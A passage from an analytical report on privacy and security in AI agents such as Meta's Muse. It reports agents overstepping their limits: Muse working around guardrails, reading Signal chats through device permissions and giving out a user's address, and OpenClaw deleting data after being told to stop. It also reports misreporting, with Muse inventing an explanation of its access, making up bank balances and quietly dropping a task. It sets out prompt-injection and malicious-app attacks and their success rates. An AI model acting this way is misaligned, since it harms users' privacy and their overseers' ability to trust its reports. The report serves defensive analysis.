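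Some of the accusations have also been wrong or unsupported. Frenkel (2026) argues in *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia’s Messaging App Max* that rumours credit the app with functions it most likely lacks and distract people from the real dangers. According to TechNadu's *Russian Researcher Alleges MAX App Includes Surveillance Features, VPN Detection Capabilities*, RKS Global, a digital-rights organisation focused on Russia, found no evidence that Max secretly takes and transmits screenshots, though it had only read the app's code and not run it.

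The objection is fair against headlines that treat the five capabilities as proof of spying, but it is a weaker reason to rely on VK's restraint. The researchers watched their own test accounts, and VK could configure a dissident's account differently. VK may also not be free to hold back. RKS Global's *Исследователи: MAX может незаметно активировать функции слежки за отдельными аккаунтами* (2026) notes that Russian law requires registered services to store messages for up to six months and data about them for up to three years, and to give both to the security services on request. Priyanka and colleagues cite reporting that VK was involved in nearly 46% of Russia's criminal cases over social-media posts during a fourteen-year period.

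The likelihood of abuse depends on the owner's business and the government it answers to. Tencent, Meta and VK may have similar technical powers over an agent but pose quite different risks to Ruth.

### Moving some of the control to the phone

Priyanka and colleagues want operating systems and app stores to provide protections, since a host under government pressure can't be trusted to police itself. In the short term, they propose that Android let users cut off a super-app's internet access, or allow it only while the app is in use, and restrict what the app does in the background. This would limit unnoticed data collection, but someone who needs Max to reach her child's school would have to turn the connection back on.

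Their longer-term proposals go further:

- Android would show when a user has entered a mini-program, warn her if the host captures its screen, and list her mini-programs with permissions that she could revoke there.
- It would keep a tamper-resistant log whenever the host reads or changes a mini-program's content, storage or traffic.
- Each mini-program would get its own protected storage and a secure connection to its own servers, which the host could not read or alter.
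- Developers would sign their mini-programs and record them in a public log, so that a service could check that its genuine code was running.

The log would address the lack of evidence, but the host has many legitimate reasons to interact with a mini-program, and someone would have to tell legitimate activity from abuse. App stores may struggle to enforce new rules on an unwilling owner. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Banned Russian tech giant VK slipped past Apple's App Store review* that Apple had removed VK's social network over sanctions, but that the app returned for about a day disguised as one for dog owners. Phones sold in Russia come with Max already installed, which bypasses the store.

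These measures would protect only part of the data from an agent run by the app's owner. They could keep the owner from seeing what Ruth types into the restaurant's mini-program, but the agent could still read her chats with Daniel, because those belong to the host app itself. Protecting the chats would require encrypting them so that the owner can't read them either, which Meta has said it plans to do for Muse.

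## Meta's Muse: how its permissions and approvals work

Tencent put Xiaowei into an app that already held its users' chats and payments. Meta has no comparable super-app in the United States, so when it launched Muse there on 8 September 2026, it asked people to connect their accounts one by one. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps among them. If Ruth connected her email, her calendar and a way to pay, Muse would have most of what it needs to arrange the dinner with Daniel.

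Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a personal agent that people message like a friend, either in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, send emails and book travel, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. In one of Meta's examples, which closely resembles Ruth's dinner, Muse suggests a menu for a dinner party and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Most of this is free, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

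### A computer in Meta's cloud

Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software that shares hardware with others but keeps separate files and programs. The VM stores the user's data and logins for connected services. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta divided each VM into two zones. Muse works in one zone, where it can run code, build its own tools, and read emails and web pages that may contain attacks. Security programs run in the other. An attacker who gains full control of Muse's zone should still not be able to control the security zone.

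Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, writes that any agent like Muse will make mistakes and that outsiders will sometimes attack it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed Muse to limit the damage. It pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so it evidently doesn't consider the problem solved. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta also had to urgently repair the isolation between the VMs and its own systems around the launch.

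### A message to Muse inside WhatsApp

End-to-end encryption keeps Meta from reading the messages Ruth sends to Daniel on WhatsApp. But Muse runs on Meta's servers and needs readable text to process her requests, so her messages to Muse would be readable there even if they were encrypted in transit.

*Introducing Muse* doesn't explain how a message gets from WhatsApp to the user's VM. Sheasha lists Muse's phone apps and website, but not WhatsApp, as the programs that connect to the VM directly, so the message probably passes through other Meta systems first. A chat with Muse looks much like any other WhatsApp chat, and Ruth could easily assume that it has the same protection. If Daniel messages her about his shellfish allergy and she forwards the message to Muse, she takes it out of an encrypted conversation without his knowledge.

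Muse launched without the stronger privacy protection that Meta had already built for other AI tools in WhatsApp. *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (Meta, 2025) describes the system, which handles tasks such as summarising messages. The phone first checks the server's code against a ledger outside Meta's control, then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp can't access. The model processes the request in a confidential virtual machine, which even the company running the hardware can't look into.

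Messaging Muse in WhatsApp does not appear to give it access to Ruth's other chats there. Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज?* (2026) describes unreleased code, shared by a tipster in October, which suggests that Muse could later gain access to encrypted WhatsApp chats once the user sets a security PIN. But companies often write code for features they never release.

### What Meta can still see

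Meta's policies bar it from looking inside users' VMs, but David Singleton, a vice president at its AI lab, has acknowledged that it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE. Sheasha writes that Muse also sends limited data out of the VM for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (reports on how the system is working). If Muse summarises an email for Ruth, the text probably passes through Meta's model servers.

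Axios reports that Meta can also train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Only Ruth can change that setting, although her conversations with Muse may well include Daniel's words.

Meta says Muse does not share conversations or the data in the VM with Meta's ad systems. This is a meaningful limit, but those systems can still receive information about what Muse does from other businesses. When Muse books a table, the restaurant learns about the booking, and many businesses report visits and sales to Meta's advertising tools. Ruth could then see restaurant ads on Instagram without Muse having shared anything with the ad systems.

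These are all promises about how Meta will behave, and Ruth can't verify them any more than a WeChat user can verify Tencent's. Meta's planned Confidential VM would replace some of this trust with encryption. Only the user would hold the key to the whole VM, including her data and conversations with Muse, so Meta could not read them. When Muse launched, Meta promised the Confidential VM for "later this year". News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no release, so Muse's users apparently still depend on the policy.

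If the Confidential VM does arrive, the privacy it provides will depend largely on where the language model runs. Even if Meta can't open the VM, its protection will be limited if it sends readable text to an ordinary server whenever Muse uses the model. Private Processing avoids this by running the model inside the protected environment, and Meta would need to do something similar for Muse, a much busier agent.

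### What a user can allow

Users choose which services Muse connects to and what it may do in each. For example, they can let it only read email, or also send it. Axios reports that a permission can be limited to one task, service or transaction, or to a set period. Ruth could let Muse read her calendar indefinitely but send emails only about this dinner, and only until Friday. The time limit is useful because people forget which permissions they have granted. Without one, an attacker who hijacked Muse next year could use a permission that Ruth gave for a single evening.

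Permission to read email is riskier than it sounds. Ruth's inbox contains the clinic's reminders, bank statements and everything Daniel has ever sent her. It also receives password-reset links from other services. An agent with a browser and read-only access to her email could request a reset link, open it and get into an account she never connected. The email permission alone would not prevent this, so whether the agent succeeded would depend on how Meta's checks handled the browser's traffic.

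Ruth can disconnect her email at any time, but that may not remove what Muse has already learned from it. Muse keeps a memory, and users can tell it to forget specific things, but Ruth can only do that if she knows what it remembers.

### Sending one email

Suppose that Ruth has allowed Muse to read and send email, and asks it to invite Daniel to dinner on Friday.

1. Muse reads her calendar and Daniel's recent emails, then writes a draft. Separate models inspect what goes into and comes out of Muse's main model, partly to detect prompt injection.
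2. Muse proposes an action, which is to send this text to Daniel's address from Ruth's account. It can't do so by itself, because everything it sends to the outside world has to pass through Sentinel, a separate program in the same VM.
3. Sentinel compares the proposal with the existing permissions. It can allow the action, block it, or ask Ruth. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, including sending an email.
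4. Ruth receives an approval request. It comes to her directly and not through Muse's model, so an attacker who has taken over the model can't reword the question.
5. If she approves, a program outside Muse's zone supplies her real login to the email service. Muse itself has only a stand-in. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi calls these stand-ins "surrogate tokens".
6. The email goes out, and the audit trail records it.

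If Ruth had given Muse read-only permission, Sentinel should block the email at step 3. If she had asked Muse to look up Daniel's last message, Sentinel could allow that without interrupting her.

Muse doesn't have Ruth's login, so a hijacked Muse can't give her password to an attacker to use on another computer. The one-time card numbers Muse uses for purchases protect her card details in a similar way. Neither measure stops an attacker from acting through Muse while her accounts are connected, so step 3 still has to catch the bad email.

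Meta says the audit trail is a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. WeChat's changelog lists less than this for ordinary users of Xiaowei. If Daniel mentioned a strange email, Ruth could look up when Muse sent it. But a log of permitted actions may not reveal that anything went wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

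### Why the check sits outside the model

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves, deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. Axios, citing Yue's post on X, reports that the agent deleted files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email. Vucense, a much less established site, gives a different account of what was lost. It says that the agent deleted some 200 messages from her inbox and ignored her commands to stop.

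Yue's job is to make AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that a language model receives "stop" and "ask me first" only as text, which it usually follows but can fail to follow. During a long task, an agent may also have to shorten older text to make room for new material, and it can lose an instruction in the process.

Sentinel's checks still apply if Muse loses an instruction. An inbox is outside the VM, so Muse would have to send each deletion through Sentinel, which could refuse it or wait for Ruth's answer. This works only if the rules treat deleting emails as sensitive. If the user has given general permission to tidy the inbox, Sentinel may let all 200 deletions through.

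Better training reduces the need for such a barrier but doesn't remove it. In one test of prompt injection, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Outsiders would have many chances to attack an agent that reads Ruth's email every day for years.

Sometimes the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt listed routine set-up steps, along with an instruction to read a file of secret login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but the user had apparently asked for these steps. Anthropic concluded that only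 limits on which files the agent can open and where it can send data would work in such a case.

A program outside the model can also fail, because it enforces only the rules that someone wrote. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved internet addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account could make Claude upload the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list. Muse could have the same problem with a restaurant's booking site. If Ruth approves the site, a hijacked agent could paste her bank balance into the box for special requests.

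Sheasha writes that Muse can't override Sentinel, but Muse may still be able to mislead it. Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, which suggests that a model makes some of its decisions. If so, an attacker might find wording that gets both Muse and Sentinel to treat a harmful email as routine. Sentinel would then be an extra obstacle, and probably a useful one, but not a hard limit like the one that applies to the password.

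### Approval fatigue

Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with access as broad as Muse's, and Ruth supervises the most sensitive actions.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The company calls this approval fatigue and says it appeared within weeks of the tool's release. Most of these users were software developers, who could understand the commands they were approving. Muse's approval requests are easier to read than code, but its users are less likely to check them for problems.

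The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that people were careless. If 199 of every 200 requests are fine, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.5% of all requests, and someone who taps "yes" without reading approves 100%. The approval rate is almost no guide to how many of the bad requests each user stops, which is what matters.

Suppose an agent sends its user 20 approval requests a day, and 1 in 200 is wrong, meaning she would refuse it if she read it properly. About 37 of her 7,300 requests a year would then be wrong. If she catches 80% of those, she misses about 7 a year. If fatigue lowers her catch rate to 20%, she misses about 29. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of Muse, and the misses would differ greatly in importance, since one might be an unnecessary calendar invitation and another the request to Daniel for $42.

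Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval before sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Whether this helps depends on how well Muse chooses what to ask about. Suppose it asks 5 times a day and takes the other 15 actions without asking, and that the user, interrupted less often, again catches 80% of the wrong requests she sees.

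| Requests shown per day | Share of all wrong actions that she gets to see | Share of those that she catches | Wrong actions that go through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 80% | About 7 |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | About 29 |
| 5, chosen well | 83% | 80% | About 12 |
| 5, chosen at random | 25% | 80% | About 29 |

The 83% comes from a related system, Claude Code, to which Anthropic added a mode that approves safer actions automatically. The mode catches about 83% of the cases in which the agent does more than it should. With a filter that good, asking the user less often cuts errors by more than half compared with showing every request to a tired user. If the filter were no better than chance, her renewed attention wouldn't help, because most of the wrong actions would never reach her. A user who reviews 5 well-chosen requests a day still catches fewer errors than one who reviews 20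 with full attention, but few people could stay that attentive for a year.

Anthropic also cut permission requests by 84% by confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. Muse's VM offers the same benefit when Muse writes code or organises its own files. It helps much less with arranging a dinner, because almost every useful step involves someone outside the VM.

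Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent approve its own steps about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. To interrupt an agent, someone has to be watching it. Muse is meant to carry on after Ruth has closed the app, so she may not see a mistake until Daniel replies.

### Errors that Sentinel can't catch

Sentinel checks what Muse does to the outside world, so it has no action to block if Muse falsely tells Ruth that the restaurant has confirmed a meal without shellfish. That statement may then lead her to approve a valid booking. Muse can also be wrong about its own conduct. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) reports that, in a dispute over how Muse had obtained a user's messages, Muse made up its first explanation. Ruth should therefore check the audit trail before she believes what Muse tells her it did.

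Muse can also make a poor decision that passes every check. For example, it might email Daniel to ask for $42 when Ruth meant to treat him. The email goes to a real friend, from the right account, under a valid permission, so Sentinel can't detect the mistake without information about what Ruth intended. Sentinel can ask Ruth to approve the email, and she will probably refuse if she reads the request. But a request to approve an invitation won't show that Muse overlooked a better evening, or that Daniel hates the restaurant and said so in an email last spring. Ruth would have to repeat much of Muse's work to find that out.

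The hardest case is Muse misusing information it has permission to read. It could notice the clinic appointment in Ruth's calendar and steer her towards a quieter, more expensive restaurant without telling her why, and Sentinel would see only a booking she had approved. Device permissions can also let Muse read well beyond the accounts she connected. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* that Muse could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, through phone notifications. To protect against such misuse, Ruth would have to limit what Muse can read, but without access to Daniel's messages it wouldn't know about his allergy.

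## Muse's first months: errors, disputed consent and unrequested messages

Meta designed Muse so that users choose what it can read and must confirm its most sensitive actions. In its first three months, several people reported that it had read things or taken actions without their consent. Meta usually replied that Muse acts only on permissions its users have given. Few of these disputes have a clear answer, because the public evidence is mostly screenshots, recollections and posts by Meta staff.

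### Complaints from inside Meta

Meta delayed Muse's release in April to make it more secure. At its September launch, Vishal Shah, the company's vice president of AI products, said this work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" for safety and privacy, but that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report from launch day, describes employees' internal posts from that time.

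According to one post, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent worked around its guardrails and exposed the person's iCloud photos. The request allowed Muse to look at the party pictures, but it is unclear whether the person had connected the whole photo library, or who could see the photos afterwards. Employees also reported that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. Meta did not immediately comment on these incidents.

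Other failures were easier to miss. When an employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored errors, and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. If Ruth asked Muse to watch for a Friday table and it stopped checking, she would assume the restaurant was still full, and no approval request would alert her to the problem.

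Muse also worked well for some of the staff. One found it so useful for arranging a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that they called it "the third participant". People who get that much help from an agent will probably give it more access.

### The columnist's text messages

Later in September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, the co-host of a podcast. Moments later, Muse sent Aten a notification that suggested turning the conversation into a column and offered to prepare the research. It also flagged a message from Aten's editor about a column due on Monday. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten says that he hadn't asked Muse to do this and remembers explicitly refusing it access.

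Meta disputed this. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, replied that Muse can read texts on a Mac only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets an app open protected files, and Muse's own connector for Messages, Apple's texting app. Сизов (2026), in *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу*, gives Stone's reply in Ukrainian.

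Reece, a Mac software developer, checked the first of these settings. Reece's app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's app sandbox, could not open the database where Messages stores texts, because macOS blocks this without Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database through Terminal, a built-in program that may already have that access, but macOS showed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece is therefore fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission.

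Muse might also have read the texts off the screen, a possibility that neither Stone's reply nor Reece's tests addressed. In November, Reuters found that Muse could read Signal, another messaging app, on a Mac by taking screenshots and using Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities operate a computer. If Aten had allowed those functions during set-up, Muse might have read an open Messages window even with both of Stone's settings off. In that case, Aten's account of refusing access to Messages and Meta's account of the database could both be correct. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the November tests used Signal, not Messages.

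Muse's own explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications. Reece considers this a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up. TechRadar's article describes it as a lie, but a lie would require Muse to have had information about how it got the messages, which it may have lacked. A language model answers such a question by generating a plausible reply from the text it has been given. Unless the software labels each piece of text with its origin, the reply is a guess about whether a message came from a file, a notification or a screenshot.

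For this reason, an agent's account of its own access is poor evidence, whether it incriminates the company or clears it. In Aten's case, the permissions that macOS recorded that day would be much better evidence. So would Muse's audit trail, provided it lists what the agent reads as well as what it does. Reece notes that it is very hard to establish afterwards what went wrong, so a user who gets a strange message from Muse should save both records immediately.

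### A buyer at the door

Threads user Matt Robb used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes the screenshots he published. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the building and waited. Robb learned of the visit only afterwards, from Muse, and told it to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

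Meta's David Singleton replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Those earlier findings don't explain what happened to Robb, and Meta was judging its own product from records that outsiders can't see. But the screenshots don't show that Muse exceeded its permissions either, as Sood points out.

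Whether the agent had authority to give out an address depends largely on Robb's instructions. Someone selling a used item locally normally has to tell the buyer where and when to collect it, so under the doctrine of implied authority, "sell this for me" might have been enough. A competent human assistant would still have told Robb that a stranger was on the way.

The incident also shows a weakness in checking messages one at a time. A price, an address and a time are each ordinary things to send a buyer, but together they brought a stranger to Robb's home. If Muse never asked for approval, Meta would need to treat a home address as sensitive. If it did ask, and Robb approved without realising what would follow, Meta would need a plainer question, such as "Tell this buyer to come to your home at six?"

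A rule in Sentinel would be a safer fix than Robb's new instruction, which Muse might lose.

### Contractors and public chat logs

Other people might also learn what users had told Muse. In September, Meta was expanding a trial in which Muse made phone calls for its users. Pearl (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, reported that the company had tested passing some tasks to a "human concierge", who made the call instead. One of these contractors reportedly behaved in a racist way. If Ruth asked Muse to phone the restaurant, a contractor might hear about Daniel's allergy, which she may be willing to share with software but not with a stranger. The restaurant might also blame her for how the contractor behaved.

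On 20 October, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that sensitive chat logs from Muse were open to the public and took no hacking skill to read.

### A reminder about a Signal message

The Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) made the largest set of complaints public on 18 November. It draws on more than two dozen internal posts, many from a group where Meta's employees report problems to the team that builds Muse.

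Muse reminded one employee, who used it on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister. She wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague had received unrequested messages related to apps he hadn't connected. He looked into it and found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

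A Meta spokesperson gave a different account, saying that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications and that this option is not specific to Muse (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*).

The two accounts may be compatible. The employee could have granted the Android permission while hurrying through set-up, and Muse could then have used it by default for notifications from every app. She would then have formally consented, although a dark pattern on the set-up screen could make that consent nearly meaningless. Alternatively, the staff version may have come with the permission already on, in which case she would not have consented.

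To find out how Muse could have read the message, Reuters ran tests together with Signal employees and researchers from the AI Now Institute, a non-profit concerned with the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools. In both cases, Muse bypassed the Connector, which lets users choose the apps it may access, and relied on permissions from the initial set-up. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

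Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) explains that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. A message has to become readable on the recipient's phone, where a notification preview can display it.

This incident has the strongest evidence of any. Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so its staff weren't neutral, but Reuters took part in the tests, and Meta, in its replies, described how users grant the permissions and did not deny that Muse can use them this way. The tests show less about why the reminder appeared, because the testers had asked Muse to read Signal and the employee had not.

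Meta says that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen. That is fairly clear consent to let Muse operate the computer. But a user can agree without realising that Muse will also be able to read her encrypted chats, because it isn't clear from the terms "accessibility" and "notifications" which apps' contents they cover.

Ruth could easily make this mistake. Suppose she connects only her calendar to Muse. She sees one entry in the list of connected apps and reasonably concludes that Muse can't read Daniel's messages to her. But if she has also granted Muse notification access on an Android phone, it may see many of his messages as they arrive. This would surprise her even though she gave valid permission. Daniel can't prevent it by using an encrypted app.

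A clearer request would describe the result: "Muse will be able to read messages that appear in your notifications, including those from Signal." Some users would still agree, since they might welcome a reminder to answer a sister's message. Others would refuse, or hide message text in their notification previews.

In the week of the Reuters investigation, Apple released a Mac system update that restricted the accessibility route and introduced permissions meant for agents. Users can now choose what access to give an agent through the operating system, which Meta doesn't control.

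### Bank balances and other people's errands

Another employee regularly asked Muse about tides and weather for fishing. Early in November, one of its replies ended with "two bank updates": $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse or given it a bank account, and feared the figures were someone else's. Colleagues received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Muse offered to contact a seller about a coffee table, which the employee said was "not my conversation".

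A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to be inventing messages in response. He wrote that the invented messages tended to be about the most uncomfortable topics, such as finances, security and safety. Some users had received updates on their Bitcoin balances.

This explanation is plausible, because a prompt to contact the user can arrive when there is nothing to report, and a model that doesn't stay silent has to write about something. The employee didn't explain why the topics were so alarming, but the model may have learned from its training text that important notifications are usually about money or security.

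Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples in the investigation "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which Meta had already addressed, but he did not say that all of them were. Ma makes the stronger claim that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not say who confirmed this. Reuters had seen the posts but could not establish whether Muse had made up the balances or shown people someone else's data.

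The explanation also doesn't fit every complaint equally well.

| What staff reported | Did Muse make it up? | Did it come from another user's account? | Did it come from the user's own device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder to answer a sister on Signal | Unlikely, since the sister and the app were real | Unlikely | Probably, since the tests found a route |
| Two bank balances | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely, since the employee didn't recognise them |
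| An offer to contact a coffee-table seller | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely, since the employee didn't recognise the conversation |
| Products that nobody had ordered | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |

The employee who received the balances could not tell whether they were leaked or invented, because checking a figure like $2,722.58 would have required other people's bank records. The exact cents do not prove the balance was real, since a language model can write a precise number as easily as a round one. Asking Muse would not have settled the question either, for the reason Aten's case illustrates.

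Meta is in a better position, because it could check whether the balances were in the text that the model received before writing the message. If they weren't, Muse probably made them up. The separate virtual machines make a mix-up between accounts less likely but don't rule it out. Muse also sends some data outside them to run the language model, and a fault there could in principle attach one person's text to another's request.

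The person whose data leaks is even less likely to find out. If Muse told a stranger about Ruth's clinic appointment, the stranger might complain to Meta, but Ruth would hear nothing.

Invented information can also do harm. If Muse told Ruth she had $2,722.58 in an account that held $60, she might approve the $84 for dinner and go overdrawn. If it invented a message from Daniel calling off the evening, she might cancel the reservation. After several false alarms about money, she might ignore a real fraud warning.

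Meta benefits when people return to Muse, and has disclosed that around a quarter of account holders do so each day. Meta bears some responsibility for the alarming messages even if it wanted none of them, because it chose to have the agent start conversations. It might prevent many of them by letting Muse contact a user between sessions only when it can link to the email, event or transaction that prompted the message. The user could then check the message against its source.

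An employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Because Muse also invented purchases, the booking would first need to be verified. If it was real, either the approval step had failed or the employee had unknowingly allowed the booking through an earlier permission. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, so the company could argue that the employee should pay.

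### How far the reports can be trusted

The internal posts are little help in estimating how often Muse makes such mistakes. People had downloaded the app more than 10 million times by November, and employees write in a feedback group mainly when something has gone wrong. Meta also points out that its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions unavailable elsewhere. So some of the faults may never have reached ordinary users. That caution is reasonable for the bank balances but weaker for Signal, because people outside Meta took part in the tests.

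The number of reports could also understate the problem. Meta's employees know the product unusually well and have somewhere to report its behavior, while someone else might dismiss an unfamiliar bank balance as spam. Aten and Robb were outside users, but each case rests largely on one person's description of events, and both became widely known because they were striking.

MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported on 24 November that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading an investigation by several states into reports that Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. If the states obtain Meta's server records, they could check whether the $2,722.58 came from another customer's account.

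## An experiment with malicious apps and nine phone agents

People outside Meta could not tell whether Muse had shown its user a stranger's bank balance or made one up. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by planting records on test phones and checking where they end up. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Asked for My Data?*, using a test framework named MobiBound. They built apps that try to get private data from other apps through the user's agent. The attempts succeeded in 13,835 of 14,650 trials, or 94.44%.

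### How an agent gets data past the phone's defences

App isolation and permissions limit only what each app can do by itself. An agent that operates the phone for its user can read one app's screen and type into another, just as the user could.

In the paper's main example, a user asks her agent to check on a refund. The shopping app is malicious and displays a message saying the refund account must first be verified, with a request for the card number and current balance from her banking app. The agent opens the banking app, reads both, goes back and types them in. The shopping app never touched the bank's files, so the phone's defences worked as designed, but the shop now has financial data the user never meant to share.

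The app does this by telling the agent what to fetch and withholding the refund status until it receives the data. This gives an agent built to finish tasks a reason to comply. A person doing the same task would probably wonder why a shop needs her bank balance.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three patterns. The agent may copy data from one app to another, as it did with the card number. It may share data through a normal channel, such as the phone's share button. Or it may grant the malicious app lasting access by pressing "Allow" on a permission request.

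Lasting access does the most damage. Copying exposes only what the agent can see on the screen. Sharing usually exposes one item, though it may contain more than the agent looked at. In one demonstration, a shared travel note included a home address and a friend's phone number. But once an agent grants access to the contacts, the app can read the whole address book without the agent's help, including entries added after the task ends. If Ruth's agent granted that access, the app could keep collecting her friends' details, including Daniel's, until she noticed the permission and withdrew it.

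### Results by agent, model and type of data

The researchers covered 11 types of private data, including contacts, photos, location, health records and data that a bank or shop keeps in its own app. They built 83 scenarios: 34 on Android, 28 on the iPhone and 21 on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. All nine agents ran on Android, seven of them also ran on the iPhone, and four ran on HarmonyOS. Each agent ran every scenario for its systems five times with each of five language models, which gives (34 × 9 + 28 × 7 + 21 × 4) × 5 × 5 = 14,650 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the planted data reached the malicious app.

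The choice of agent made little difference. The attacks' success rate ranged from 92.5% to 96.4% across all combinations of agent and operating system. The model mattered more, with a rate of 81.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 96.5% and 98.9% for the other four models. The attacks worked on all 11 types of data. Phones protect an app's private storage most strictly, yet the agents copied data out of it in 93.2% of trials and shared it in 90.0%.

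The attack failed in 815 trials. In 458 of them, the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. In the other 357, which is 2.4% of all trials, it refused or cancelled the operation. More capable agents would get stuck less often, so the attack could become more reliable unless their judgement also improves.

Wu and colleagues also repeated 391 successful attacks, this time letting the agents finish the task without handing over the data. The agents still handed it over in 51.9% of cases.

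### What a test with purpose-built apps can show

The 94.44% is the attack's success rate once a user has installed a malicious app and sent an agent into it, not an estimate of how often users do that. The researchers designed the apps around the attack and kept only scenarios in which it had a workable route on the phone. They also built the app that stood in for a bank. They showed the three patterns with Alipay, Google Keep and Google Contacts, but the data still went to an app they had built.

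Four malware scanners flagged none of the 83 malicious apps, which contain only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions. An app-store reviewer might still notice a shopping app that requests bank balances, but the researchers did not test this by submitting the apps to public stores.

Neither Xiaowei nor Muse was among the nine agents, and the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not those companies' strongest. Stronger models may resist better. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested a different attack on Android, using text inside one app to try to redirect a message to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose the attacker's target in 59 trials, while the much smaller Phi-3-mini chose it in 19 of 20. Ahn and Lee caution that zero successes in one set-up do not prove robustness. MobiBound's requests may be harder to recognise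 than this attack because they look like part of the user's task. Tencent runs Xiaowei on a small model to save money, so results for weaker models remain relevant.

### Eight defences

Five of the eight defences that Wu and colleagues tested try to improve or check the agent's decisions. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded against one agent, Open-AutoGLM, averaged over the five models.

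| Defence | Copying | Sharing | Lasting access | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| A ban added to the user's request | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% | 50.1% |
| Privacy principles in the agent's standing instructions | 91.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Both of these | 67.3% | 71.9% | 20.0% | 49.4% |
| A check that each action fits the task | 94.6% | 93.3% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
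| A check on data transfers and permissions | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

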